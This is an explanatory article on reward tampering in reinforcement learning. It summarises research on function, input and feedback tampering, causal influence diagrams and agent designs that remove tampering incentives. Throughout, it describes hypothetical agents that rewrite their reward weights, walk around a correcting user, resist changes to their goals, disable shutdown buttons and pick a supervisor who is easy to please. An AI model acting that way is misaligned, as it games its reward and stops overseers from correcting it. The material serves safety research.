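# Reward-Function Tampering, Reward-Input Tampering and Feedback Tampering: How They Differ and Whether They Depend on a Mistaken Self-Model

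## What reward tampering is and how causal influence diagrams describe it

Reward tampering is behaviour in which an artificial agent gains reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task its designers intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, receives observations and a numerical reward, and looks for a way of acting that maximises its total reward. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A self-driving car might receive a positive reward on arrival and a negative one whenever it breaks a traffic rule. The designers choose the rewards but leave the behaviour to the agent, and a capable agent may find ways of getting reward that nobody wanted.

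Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several kinds of reward tampering and describe each with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what an agent can influence and what its objective depends on. They analyze incentives, meaning what an agent stands to gain from a given change to the world. A further question is whether an agent that tampers misunderstands itself. It might have a false picture of its own hardware and code, or it might have an accurate picture and an objective that makes tampering worthwhile. The answer may differ between kinds of tampering.

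### The reward process

The running example in Everitt and Hutter is a small grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the same task is set up in a real room. A camera films the goal area, a program on a nearby computer turns the camera image into a reward, and a human supervisor checks occasionally and corrects the program when it has rewarded the wrong thing. The camera, program and supervisor together form the reward process, which is everything that produces the agent's reward. The agent can reach and interfere with all three.

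If the agent breaks into the computer and changes the program, or overwrites the number that the program puts out, it commits function tampering. If it leaves the program alone and tapes a picture of diamonds over the camera lens, it commits input tampering: the program runs exactly as before, on a false image. Feedback tampering goes through the supervisor. The agent might lock the door so that no correction arrives while a faulty program keeps paying out, or it might mislead the supervisor into a correction that raises the reward without improving the work. (A revised version of the paper counts feedback tampering as a form of function tampering.)

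A reward process can change because an agent tampers with it, a supervisor corrects its program, or an accident such as a power surge scrambles its memory. Everitt and Hutter distinguish these cases by what started the change and whether it serves the user, the agent's objective or neither. They want agents that avoid accidents and tampering but accept correction, so a design that freezes the reward process would not satisfy them.

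### Observed and intended reward

Two formulas make the difference between doing the task and collecting the reward exact. Let S_t stand for the state of the world at time t, and let R be a fixed rule that turns a state and a set of parameters into a number. The parameters in force at time t are Θ_t. In the example they are two weights, one for each diamond in the goal area and one for each rock. The observed reward, the number that the agent actually receives, is

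R(S_t; Θ_t).

The intended reward is

R(S_t; Θ*),

where Θ* stands for the parameters that would reward exactly the task the designers want done. Θ* may not exist in written form anywhere. It is a standard for judging the implemented parameters, and the agent never receives a reward computed from it.

Suppose one diamond and three rocks lie outside the room, and Θ* gives each diamond in the room a weight of +1 and each rock a weight of −1. An agent that brings in only the diamond earns an observed reward and an intended reward of 1. If the program's weight for rocks changes to +1 and the agent brings in everything, the observed reward is 1 + 3 = 4, while the intended reward, which still uses Θ*, is 1 − 3 = −2.

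In function tampering, the agent changes Θ_t. In feedback tampering, it changes the data from the supervisor, which influence the next parameters, Θ_{t+1}. A program that works from a camera has no direct access to the state, so its observed reward is R(O_t; Θ_t), where O_t is its observation. In input tampering, the agent distorts O_t. With a picture of five diamonds over the lens, for example, it receives a reward of 5 although Θ_t is still correct, the goal area is empty and the intended reward is 0.

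From here on, "standard RL agent" means an agent that maximises the sum of the rewards it will observe, whatever produces them. Its objective does not include Θ*. This makes no practical difference as long as observed and intended reward rise and fall together, but when they diverge, the agent follows the observed reward.

### Tampering and gaming

The designer could also have given rocks the wrong weight from the start by typing a plus sign instead of a minus sign. An agent that then fills the goal area with rocks ends up in the same room, with the same observed reward of 4 and intended reward of −2, but it has exploited the designer's mistake without changing the program. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming, and they reserve "reward tampering" for cases where the agent modifies the process that computes the reward. Reward hacking covers both. In a post for the series *Towards Causal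 Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues say reward hacking happens when a misspecified objective function can be satisfied without doing the intended task. They contrast it with misgeneralisation, in which the feedback may have been correct but the system extrapolates from it in ways its designers did not intend.

Tampering also differs from gaming in what the agent changes. Normally an agent changes the world to match its objective, for example by carrying a diamond to the goal, but an agent that tampers changes the objective to match the world. Gaming a bad objective counts as the normal strategy, because the agent leaves the objective unchanged.

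The distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering matters when choosing a remedy. A common remedy for gaming is online reward modelling, in which a user keeps giving feedback and the system keeps updating the reward function from it. When the agent finds a high-reward but useless strategy, the user rates it poorly. Such corrections are the reason for keeping a user involved, but that involvement also gives the agent someone to influence. A remedy for tampering may not reduce gaming, because an agent with no incentive to change its reward function will still exploit an error in it, such as a misplaced plus sign.

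Input tampering is harder to separate from gaming. The revised paper describes it as a special variety of gaming, because the agent fools an intact reward function. It differs from other gaming because the agent has disturbed the relation between the relevant features of the world and the function's input, beyond the variation that the designers allowed for. An agent does this if it tapes a picture over its camera lens, but not if it only turns the head that holds the camera.

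### Causal influence diagrams

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a collection of nodes with edges joining some of them. In a directed graph, the edges are arrows. A directed path follows the arrows forward, so A → B → C is a directed path from A to C, while A ← B → C contains no directed path between A and C. A directed graph is acyclic if no directed path leads back to its starting point.

The arrows in a graph are causal when they represent what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and both the sprinkler and the rain affect how slippery the pavement is. A graph with some of these arrows reversed, so that slipperiness points to rain, can fit the same observations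 equally well, but it wrongly implies that making the pavement slippery with a bucket of water could bring rain. Changing a variable directly in this way is called an intervention, and it removes the arrows into that variable from the graph. For example, once the farmer sets the sprinkler by hand, the season no longer affects how long it runs.

Influence diagrams are an older tool, which analysts used to help people make decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn the tool around and use it to predict what a system will do if its training optimises a given objective. Their causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three types of node:

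- Chance nodes, which are round, stand for events and quantities in the world. (The 2021 paper calls them structure nodes.)
- Decision nodes, which are square, stand for the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes, which have the shape of a diamond, stand for what the agent is maximising. If there are several, the agent maximises their sum.

Arrows into chance and utility nodes are solid and represent causal influence. Dotted arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what information the agent has when it decides. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, may depend only on nodes with an information link to the decision.

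The room with the rocks can be drawn as a small diagram. The decision A is the agent's choice of a plan for the day. The agent can see L, the layout of the room in the morning, before it decides, so a dotted arrow runs from L to A. Three variables come after the decision. S is the contents of the goal area in the evening, Θ is the weights in the reward program, and F is the condition of the floor. The utility node R is the evening's reward. Solid arrows run from L to S, from A to S, Θ and F, and from S and Θ to R.

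Influencing a variable X is an instrumental goal if the agent does it because it raises the objective. Everitt and colleagues prove that this can happen only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility in the causal influence diagram. This means the agent must be able to affect X, and X must affect what the agent is maximising.

| Quantity | Can the decision affect it? | Does it affect the reward? | Possible instrumental goal? |
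|---|---|---|---|
| L, morning layout | No | Yes | No |
| F, condition of the floor | Yes | No | No |
| S, contents of the goal area | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Θ, weights in the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The path through S is the one the designers want the agent to use. The path through Θ is function tampering.

The rule is based on a definition that uses a thought experiment. All the effects of the agent's best plan are kept except its effect on X, which is replaced with the effect some other plan would have had. If this changes the expected reward, and does so for every optimal plan, the agent has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on X. In the example, the best plan is to flip the weight for rocks and bring everything in, for a reward of 4. If the goal area stays full but the weights are those that a plan without tampering would have left in place, the reward drops to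 −2, so there is an incentive on Θ. If only the floor is changed back to unscratched, the reward is still 4, so there is no incentive on F, even though the agent may scratch the floor as a side effect of every optimal plan.

The same paper applies the rule to a system that recommends posts and receives reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. The paper proposes rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. This removes the arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward, while the system still has reason to pick posts that the user would like. The change works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked and has not absorbed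 the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and Hutter trace each tampering problem they consider to a path in a diagram, and solve it with a design change that removes the path. They trust locks and encryption less because they think a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

A directed path to the reward can pass through an information link into one of the agent's own later decisions. For example, an agent that must decide again in the afternoon may want to wipe its camera lens at noon to see better, and the wiping then affects the reward through the afternoon decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates such incentives for information from incentives for direct control. In its fitness-tracker example, the incentives on the step count and the tracker's firmware are for information, and those on physical activity are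 for control. In Everitt and Hutter's 2019 analysis, an incentive counts as a tampering incentive only if it is for control and the agent can act on it.

### What a diagram cannot settle

A causal influence diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. If no directed path runs from a decision through X to a utility, then influencing X is not an instrumental goal, whatever numbers are assigned to the relationships in the diagram. If there is such a path, some choice of numbers makes influencing X an instrumental goal, but the actual numbers may not. For example, Everitt and Hutter describe a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. The path through Θ still exists, but the agent gains nothing by changing the reward function. Because a path does not guarantee an incentive, they claim only that standard RL agents "may" have an incentive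 to tamper.

The proof also assumes that the diagram's arrows are correct. A designer who has not noticed that the agent can reach the computer will draw no arrow from A to Θ and will conclude from the diagram that the program is safe when it is not. Everitt and colleagues concede that the causal relations must be known in advance, though many follow directly from how engineers build the agent and its objective. They add that the diagrams do not show which of two incentives is stronger and are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time. Their theorem covers a single decision, but it can be applied to a sequence of decisions by treating the choice of a whole policy as the decision, as in the example, or by fixing the later choices beforehand.

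A trained system's behaviour depends on its training algorithm, its data and chance as well as its incentives. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because they indicate what agents will tend to do as they become more capable, and because they can be analysed before anyone can build those agents. This is reasonable for a theory of future systems, but it makes the diagrams a poor guide to how often a present system will tamper.

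### The agent inside its world

The textbook picture of reinforcement learning separates the agent from its environment, and reward comes from outside the agent. Much of the literature on tampering drops this separation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through the screen and acts on through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never needs to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no sharply defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world and cannot store a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. In the paper's terms, Alexei is a "dualistic" agent and Emmy is an embedded one.

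This gives a reason to treat tampering as a problem of embeddedness. A reward program that runs on a computer in the agent's environment is part of that environment. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), an earlier report that the 2019 paper supersedes, applies this point to the whole agent. The environment can affect the agent other than through its observations, for example by damaging its internals, so the agent may be able to alter its own reward function by acting on the environment. Similarly, the post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* says that tampering is possible whenever the agent can do something in the environment that changes the implemented reward function.

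However, we cannot tell from embeddedness alone whether a tampering agent is confused. Demski and Garrabrant also discuss AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Hutter that plans over all computable environments and assumes that it stands outside them. If its programmers reward it by pressing a button, Demski and Garrabrant expect AIXI to try to take control of the button, because this yields more reward than finding out what the programmers want. AIXI is a dualistic agent, and its view of its own physical existence is about as inaccurate as an agent's can be, yet it correctly predicts what controlling the button would do. In this case, tampering depends on the reward process being part of the world, but seems to depend much less on whether the agent understands that it is part of the world too.

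### Predictive and evaluative failure

Two terms will keep these possibilities apart. They are working terms of this reference, not established vocabulary.

A predictive failure is bad behaviour caused by a false prediction, which here always concerns the agent's own implementation (its hardware, code or future actions). An evaluative failure is bad behaviour that follows from correct predictions, because the agent's objective rates the wrong thing highly. We can tell them apart by supposing that the agent's self-model becomes accurate while its objective stays the same. A predictive failure would then disappear, while an evaluative failure would remain and might get worse, because the agent could use its better model of the reward process to interfere with that process.

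Whether a change to the reward program counts as tampering depends on more than the outcome. Two robots in the room with the rocks might each end up changing the program's weights. The first has worked out where the weights are stored and what they do, and it flips the weight for rocks to collect a reward of 4 instead of 1. It has made no mistake, and its failure is evaluative. The second hoses down a dusty cabinet without knowing that the computer inside computes its reward, and the water corrupts the memory. If it knew what was in the cabinet, and the damage would reduce its reward, it would keep the hose away. By the standards of Everitt and Hutter, the flooded cabinet is an accident and not tampering, which suggests that tampering is less closely tied to ignorance than one might think.

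Everitt and Hutter mostly use a single causal influence diagram to represent both reality and the agent's beliefs about it, because they assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn the general structure of its surroundings. An incentive that appears in such a shared diagram does not depend on a false belief about that structure. Where an agent's beliefs differ from reality, they draw two diagrams, one for each. Their 2018 report gives a precise example of this mismatch. A "self-corruption aware" agent predicts the consequences of adopting a policy now, including later changes to that policy. A "self-corruption unaware" agent predicts as though it would follow the policy forever, so if something does change the policy, its forecast of its own actions is false.

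The clearest example of a predictive failure in the literature is the anvil problem, in which an agent fails to foresee its own destruction. Other cases are harder to classify, such as the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. For each case, the question is whether the agent must be wrong about its own hardware, code or future actions to tamper, or would tamper just as readily if it were right.

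## An agent that can rewrite its own reward function

Everitt and Hutter, joined by Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna for the 2021 revision, study function tampering in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld with one diamond and two rocks. Two tiles hold the reward function's weights, one for diamonds and one for rocks. Each weight is either −1 or +1 and flips whenever the agent stands on its tile. When the agent comes by, a user on another tile sets both weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

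The weights start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. The user stands on the shortest path from the agent's starting tile to the objects, so an agent can avoid correction only by taking a detour.

The observed reward at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended reward uses the same formula with the weights fixed at +1 and −1. The table applies it to three possible end states. The paper does not list these totals, but they follow from the formula. Each total is a reward per time step, which the agent keeps receiving while the objects stay where they are.

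| In the goal area | Weights in force | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond alone | Diamond +1, rock −1 (after the user's correction) | 1 | 1 |
| Two rocks alone | Diamond −1, rock +1 (as at the start) | 2 | −2 |
| All three objects | Both +1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

If the agent brought in the diamond without meeting the user first, its observed reward would be −1, although the intended reward would still be 1.

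A standard RL agent's best plan yields a reward of 3. The agent can walk around the user, step once on the diamond tile so that both weights are +1, and push everything into the goal area. It could also accept the correction and then flip the weight for rocks, with the same result. The user wanted a diamond and no rocks, but gets a room that is worse than an empty one.

In the causal influence diagram of this environment, the agent's first action A_1 affects the reward through the objects, along the path A_1 → S_2 → R_2, and through the weights, along the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2. A changed weight stays changed, so another path runs from Θ_2 through Θ_3 to the next reward, R_3. Everitt and Hutter's Claim 1 is that a standard RL agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. The paths alone don't establish that it has this goal, but in this gridworld it does,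 because tampering yields a reward of 3 and no plan that respects the user's wishes yields more than 1.

### When a change counts as tampering

Everitt and Hutter define function tampering in terms of the designers' expectations. Designers assume, often without writing it down, that certain conditions will hold, and that under these conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of these conditions fail. Other changes the agent makes to its reward function don't count as tampering. For example, the agent changes the weights when it walks up to the user, which is what the designers hope it will do.

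The gridworld has two such conditions. The agent must not walk around the user, and it must not step on the tiles that hold the weights. An agent that walks around the user and gathers rocks breaks the first condition, and so it tampers, although it has not altered a single weight. (In the three-way division this is feedback tampering, since the agent has blocked a human correction.)

The definition needs more than the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent's task, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state. The gridworld fits this model if we count the settings of the two weights as part of the state. The reward is then a fixed function of the enlarged state, which multiplies each weight by the number of objects and adds the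 results. In this description the reward function stays the same throughout, and the agent has only learned that two of the tiles change the weights, set them favourably and collected the highest score.

A puzzle game could have the same board, rules and points, and a player who stepped on the diamond tile would be playing well. The two cases differ only in how the designers regard the tiles, which a Markov decision process does not represent. Everitt and Hutter add this information in their "MDP with a modifiable implemented reward function". It singles out part of the environment as the implemented function Θ_t, adds the intended function Θ*, and marks a subset of state-action pairs as those in which the intended conditions hold.

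Whether a change counts as tampering therefore depends on the designer's purposes, but the concept is still objective enough for technical work because the agent's incentives don't depend on them. The agent gains as much from flipping the weight in the puzzle game as in the gridworld, so the same analysis of its incentives applies to both. It is more awkward that the definition, read literally, also covers an agent that steps onto a weight tile by accident. The formal claims avoid this problem because they concern instrumental goals, and an agent that steps onto the tile by accident isn't pursuing one.

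### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, according to Everitt and Hutter. In 2007 he described the Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the rewrite will be useful. If a rewrite counts as useful whenever it leads to high reward under the new function, the machine can install a function that gives the maximum reward for everything. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the machine judge every rewrite by its current reward function.

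Everitt and Hutter call the general design current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. A standard RL agent that plans at time k looks for the policy with the highest expected sum, over all later times t, of

R(S_t; Θ_t).

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k).

The only difference is the index of Θ. The standard agent scores each future state with the weights that will be in place at that time, while the current-reward-function agent scores all future states with its current weights.

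In the gridworld, a current-reward-function agent starts with the wrong weights, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. By these weights, the diamond alone scores −1, the two rocks alone score 2, and all three objects score 2 − 1 = 1. Setting both weights to +1 and gathering everything used to be the best plan, but it is now worse than gathering only the rocks. The agent would score higher if its present weights were higher, but its actions cannot change those weights retroactively.

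To plan in this way, an agent must be able to find out what reward its reward function would give for a state that has not occurred. The post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* calls this query access. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives rewards only for the states it visits. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter think that most agents that plan with a model of the world could be converted to plan this way fairly easily, and that agents without such a model would be harder to convert.

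Their post also describes an experiment in this earlier gridworld, where the reward is correctly set to diamonds at the start, but there are more rocks than diamonds, and the agent can push a word on the board to make rocks rewarding instead. A standard RL agent quickly discovered that moving the word gave it more reward. A current-reward-function agent left the word alone. It had learned separate predictions of how many rocks and how many diamonds would reach the goal area, and it acted on whichever prediction was relevant under the current rule. The standard agent received more observed reward but delivered far fewer diamonds.

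The result supports the design, but the test was easy because the reward function was correct from the start. An agent that defended it against every change would have done as well as one that was indifferent to change. In the 2021 gridworld, the initial weights are wrong, so the two agents would get different outcomes.

### An agent that foresees its own change of aim

The objective of a current-reward-function agent can change from one step to the next. An agent whose weights favour rocks might spend some time pushing rocks into the goal area. If it then meets the user, who changes the weights to favour the diamond, it might spend as long pushing the rocks out again to make room. This behaviour is called time-inconsistent. A standard RL agent avoids this problem because its objective is the same at every step. Current-RF optimisation thus removes the incentive in Claim 1, but the agent's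 later objectives may conflict with its current one.

An agent that takes these disagreements into account when it plans is TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. In the gridworld, it can compare its options as follows, using its present weights throughout:

- If it passes the user, its later self will prefer diamonds and will bring in the diamond alone, which scores −1.
- If it flips the weight for diamonds, its later self will bring in everything, which scores 1.
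- If it stays away from the user and the weight tiles, its later self will still prefer rocks and will bring in both of them, which scores 2.

The agent walks around the user and gathers the rocks. Everitt and Hutter diagram this reasoning by treating the agent at each time step as a separate decision maker with its own objective. The relevant path is A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, where R_3 is the reward as scored by the first agent. The path passes through the later agent's decision, A_2, because the later weights, Θ_2, matter to the first agent's objective only through their effect on that decision.

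According to Claim 2, under three assumptions discussed below, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have for its implemented reward function is to preserve it. "Preserve" is meant slightly loosely here. The agent's goal is for its successor to choose actions that are also best by the present function. A rewrite that doubled both weights would be compatible with this goal, because it would leave the ranking of plans unchanged.

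This is a version of an older argument about AI systems in general. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is to protect their utility functions, which rate outcomes for them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, he gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps from a malicious arsonist. This would be disastrous for the agent's original goal, so the agent has every reason to prevent the change.

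The argument rules out function tampering only if the agent's goal is defined by its current weights, since setting them all to +1 would then discard that goal. Omohundro considers a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is to make the number in the register as large as possible, a subprogram that just increments the register serves that goal perfectly. Similarly, a standard RL agent pursues observed reward both before and after it changes the weights, so its goal in Omohundro's sense survives the change.

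Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made the conditions of his argument precise. For the drive to work, an agent must anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and must judge the future by its current utility function. They call such an agent "realistic" and prove that it will make only harmless modifications, meaning that its modified versions will still act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a self-modifying agent would not change its utility function, but he assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Without that assumption, his result shows only that one of the agent's best policies is safe, whereas the 2016 theorem covers all of them, even if the agent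 breaks ties at random.

"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal, which may be the wrong one. In the gridworld, the TI-considering agent ends with two rocks in the goal area and an intended reward of −2, while the standard agent, which rewrites its weights without restraint, ends with −1. Which agent does worse depends on the particular numbers, but the example shows that keeping a reward function stable gives no protection if the function was wrong to begin with. Everitt and colleagues concede in the 2016 paper that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct its utility function. They add two less obvious problems. An agent that is supposed to learn its utility function gradually has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. An agent may also stop itself from exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

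### An agent that plans as though its aim will never change

A TI-ignoring agent also scores the future with its present weights, but it plans as though it will use those weights to choose all its later actions. In reality, it will use whatever weights are in force when it acts.

At the start of the gridworld, this agent plans to gather rocks. It calculates that it will end up with two rocks, for a score of 2 per step, whether or not it passes the user. Going around the user would only delay it, so it takes the direct route past them. The user corrects the weights, and the agent replans with diamonds at +1 and rocks at −1 and brings in the diamond. It never goes near the weight tiles because they are out of its way. The observed and intended rewards are both 1.

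In the diagram of this agent's objective, a single agent takes all the actions, and no path leads from Θ_2 to any of the rewards it is maximising. According to Claim 3, if the implemented reward function satisfies two of the three assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it, whether by rewriting it or by defending it.

It also has no reason to seek correction. In the gridworld, the agent gets corrected partly because the user happens to stand on the shortest route. If the user stood in a far corner, the same agent would gather the rocks and stay there, still uncorrected. If a weight tile lay on the shortest route, the agent would step on it just as it steps on the user's tile. In the experiment with the movable word, the current-reward-function agent could likewise push the word by accident and would then start collecting rocks. Everitt and Hutter advise choosing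 between the designs according to whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it.

The idea behind the TI-ignoring agent comes from work on interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the expected reward for fetching a box to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. It has treated the interruptions as part of its task. A more capable robot might instead learn to disable the shutdown button.

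Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. A TI-ignoring agent has a similar attitude towards the user, but the two designs deal with different interventions. *New paper* (2016), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes indifference to changes in an agent's goals from indifference to changes in its policy. An interruption temporarily changes the policy but not the goal. Everitt and Hutter apply the same approach to changes in the reward function.

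Some familiar learning algorithms already behave like this. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. After every step it adjusts the estimate towards

reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. It does not matter to the rule which action the agent takes next. If a supervisor overrides the agent and makes it do something pointless, the estimate still assumes the best action. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next. Its estimates therefore fall wherever supervisors tend to step in, and it learns to avoid those places.

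Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms, such as Sarsa, evaluate the policy they are following, while off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn about the best policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the difference instead depends on whether the update uses the action the agent would have chosen or the one it ended up performing. They constructed a variant of Sarsa that takes the next action in its update from the agent's own policy instead of from what happened in the environment. This variant is still on-policy, but it ignores interventions, as Q-learning does.

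They also point out that an algorithm that ignores changes to its later actions ignores all of them, including harmful ones. For example, a robot that is about to break its own arm will plan as though the arm will keep working, and it will not learn to avoid the damage.

### How the three assumptions can fail

Claims 2 and 3 depend on arrows that are missing from the diagrams, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the reward function.

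The function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, this condition fails, and the agent may want to change its function to convince them that it will cooperate. Omohundro mentions the opposite case, in which an agent adds a desire for costly retaliation to its utility function and shows the function to its opponents to deter them. He also points out that a utility function takes up storage, so a system with a very large one might delete parts it does not expect to need and use the memory for something else. In each case, rewriting the function benefits the agent even by the standard of the old function.

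The function must also contain no information about what will happen in the world. Suppose the user knows when a delivery of rocks is due and corrects the weights more strictly just before it arrives. The weights then contain information about the delivery, and a TI-considering agent that wants rocks may tamper with them to see how the user reacts. Claim 3 does not require this assumption, because a TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will never look at its later weights.

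Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning that the reward it gives at a given time may depend on the state of the world but not on the reward function in force at that time. Omohundro describes a utility function that breaks this rule. It measures how long the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero, so the agent can best satisfy it by overwriting the stored function with zero. Designers might be more tempted to break the rule by penalizing any change to the weights in order to discourage tampering. But the agent would then have a reason to avoid the user, whose corrections also change the weights.

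Everitt and Hutter accept that many real systems will not fully satisfy these assumptions, and offer them as a checklist for individual cases. Privacy looks hardest to guarantee, because people who deal with an AI system will try to find out its goals and treat it accordingly.

### What the agent has to know about itself

A standard RL agent tampers because of how it evaluates outcomes, not because it is wrong about itself. In the gridworld, it must know that the tiles control its weights and that the weights control its reward, and both beliefs are true. The robot that knowingly flipped the weight for rocks had the same evaluative failure.

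The 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan and colleagues also confirms this. It describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers that typing a certain command instead of a move changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. The paper calls an agent "hedonistic" if it rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. For such an agent, no action is better than typing the command, since no utility function can return more than 1. The basic proof uses a hedonistic agent that does not foresee how the new function will change its later moves. But the paper adds that the result also holds for an agent that predicts those moves correctly, and so types the command knowing that it will then play chess terribly.

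Protecting a reward function, by contrast, requires an agent to predict its own behaviour accurately. The TI-considering agent avoids the user only because it correctly predicts that its corrected self would gather the diamond. It plans backwards from the last decision, calculating what its later self would do in every state and under every possible setting of the weights. To leave the bug alone, the chess agent would likewise have to predict that it would stop trying to win if it were content with any result.

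The TI-ignoring agent is harder to classify. It plans as if its later self will still want rocks, which turns out to be false as soon as it meets the user. This false premise makes it behave well, because if it expected its wants to change, it would walk around the user. So a false premise about oneself need not cause tampering, and in this design it prevents one form of tampering.

Whether the agent is mistaken depends on why it plans as if its aims will stay the same. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent may have a model of the world that includes its own modification and still optimise the objective of an agent that ignores the modification. Such an agent could correctly predict what it will do after meeting the user. It does not use the prediction, because its designers have told it to pick the plan that would be best if its aims stayed the same, so better information about itself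 would not change its behaviour.

Another agent might plan in the same way because it doesn't know that the user changes its weights, or because its designers built it to assume that nothing in the world can modify it. Both agents walk past the user on the first day. But suppose the ignorant agent wants its present weights to govern what happens later, and after a few corrections it works out what the user does. It then has the motive that Omohundro described, and it takes the detour the next time. An observer can't tell which kind of agent it is just from seeing it accept correction.

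## An agent that can influence the people who train its reward

An agent in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld can avoid the user but cannot mislead them. Human supervisors are easier to influence because they may believe a false report or give in to pressure. If several people give feedback, the agent can also choose whom to ask.

Everitt and Hutter modelled this choice in the 2019 version of their paper. Their agent can ask for feedback from an expert, who says truthfully whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, or from a fool, who always says rocks. In a simplified numerical case, the user wants diamonds, and the agent has just heard this from the expert. It has two actions left. Trying to gather a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, and trying to gather a rock always succeeds. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it gathers the object named in the most recent answer, so asking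 uses up an action without earning any reward.

| Plan | Expected reward, first action | Expected reward, second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try for a diamond twice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ask the fool, then gather a rock | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A standard RL agent asks the fool, and the user gets a rock. With only one action left, the agent would try for a diamond instead, because asking would earn no reward. Each action beyond the second adds 0.75 to the advantage of having asked, so the incentive to ask grows with the agent's planning horizon.

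The agent has only picked the adviser whose answer is easiest to satisfy. Nobody has lied to the fool or bribed him, and the reward program has worked as designed, since its rule is to follow the latest answer.

### One kind of tampering or two

The 2019 version calls this feedback tampering and separates it from tampering with the reward function's source code. The 2021 version counts both as function tampering, because both change the implemented reward function in ways the designers did not want.

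The broader category avoids some awkward decisions about classification. One example in the 2021 version is an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that always gives the maximum reward. It has forged feedback and replaced its program in one step, and it is hard to say which of the two matters. The 2021 definition counts this as tampering simply because the manufacturer expected to write the updates and the agent made that expectation false. The same remedy can also work against both rewritten code and forged feedback. A TI-ignoring agent, which scores the future with its present reward function, gains nothing from rewriting its code. It gains nothing from the fool either, because it would score the gathered rock by the expert's answer, "diamonds", and get 0.

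But the broader category hides practical differences. Designers can lock a program or log every change to it. Neither measure helps if the agent has talked a supervisor into a bad correction, because the change will appear in the log as an ordinary update from an authorised person. It is also harder to specify how the agent may influence people than how it may change code. Designers can require that the agent never write to a certain file, but they cannot require that it never influence its supervisor, who has to look at its work and react to it. The definition leaves designers to decide where influence becomes inappropriate, between showing the supervisor a result and manipulating them.

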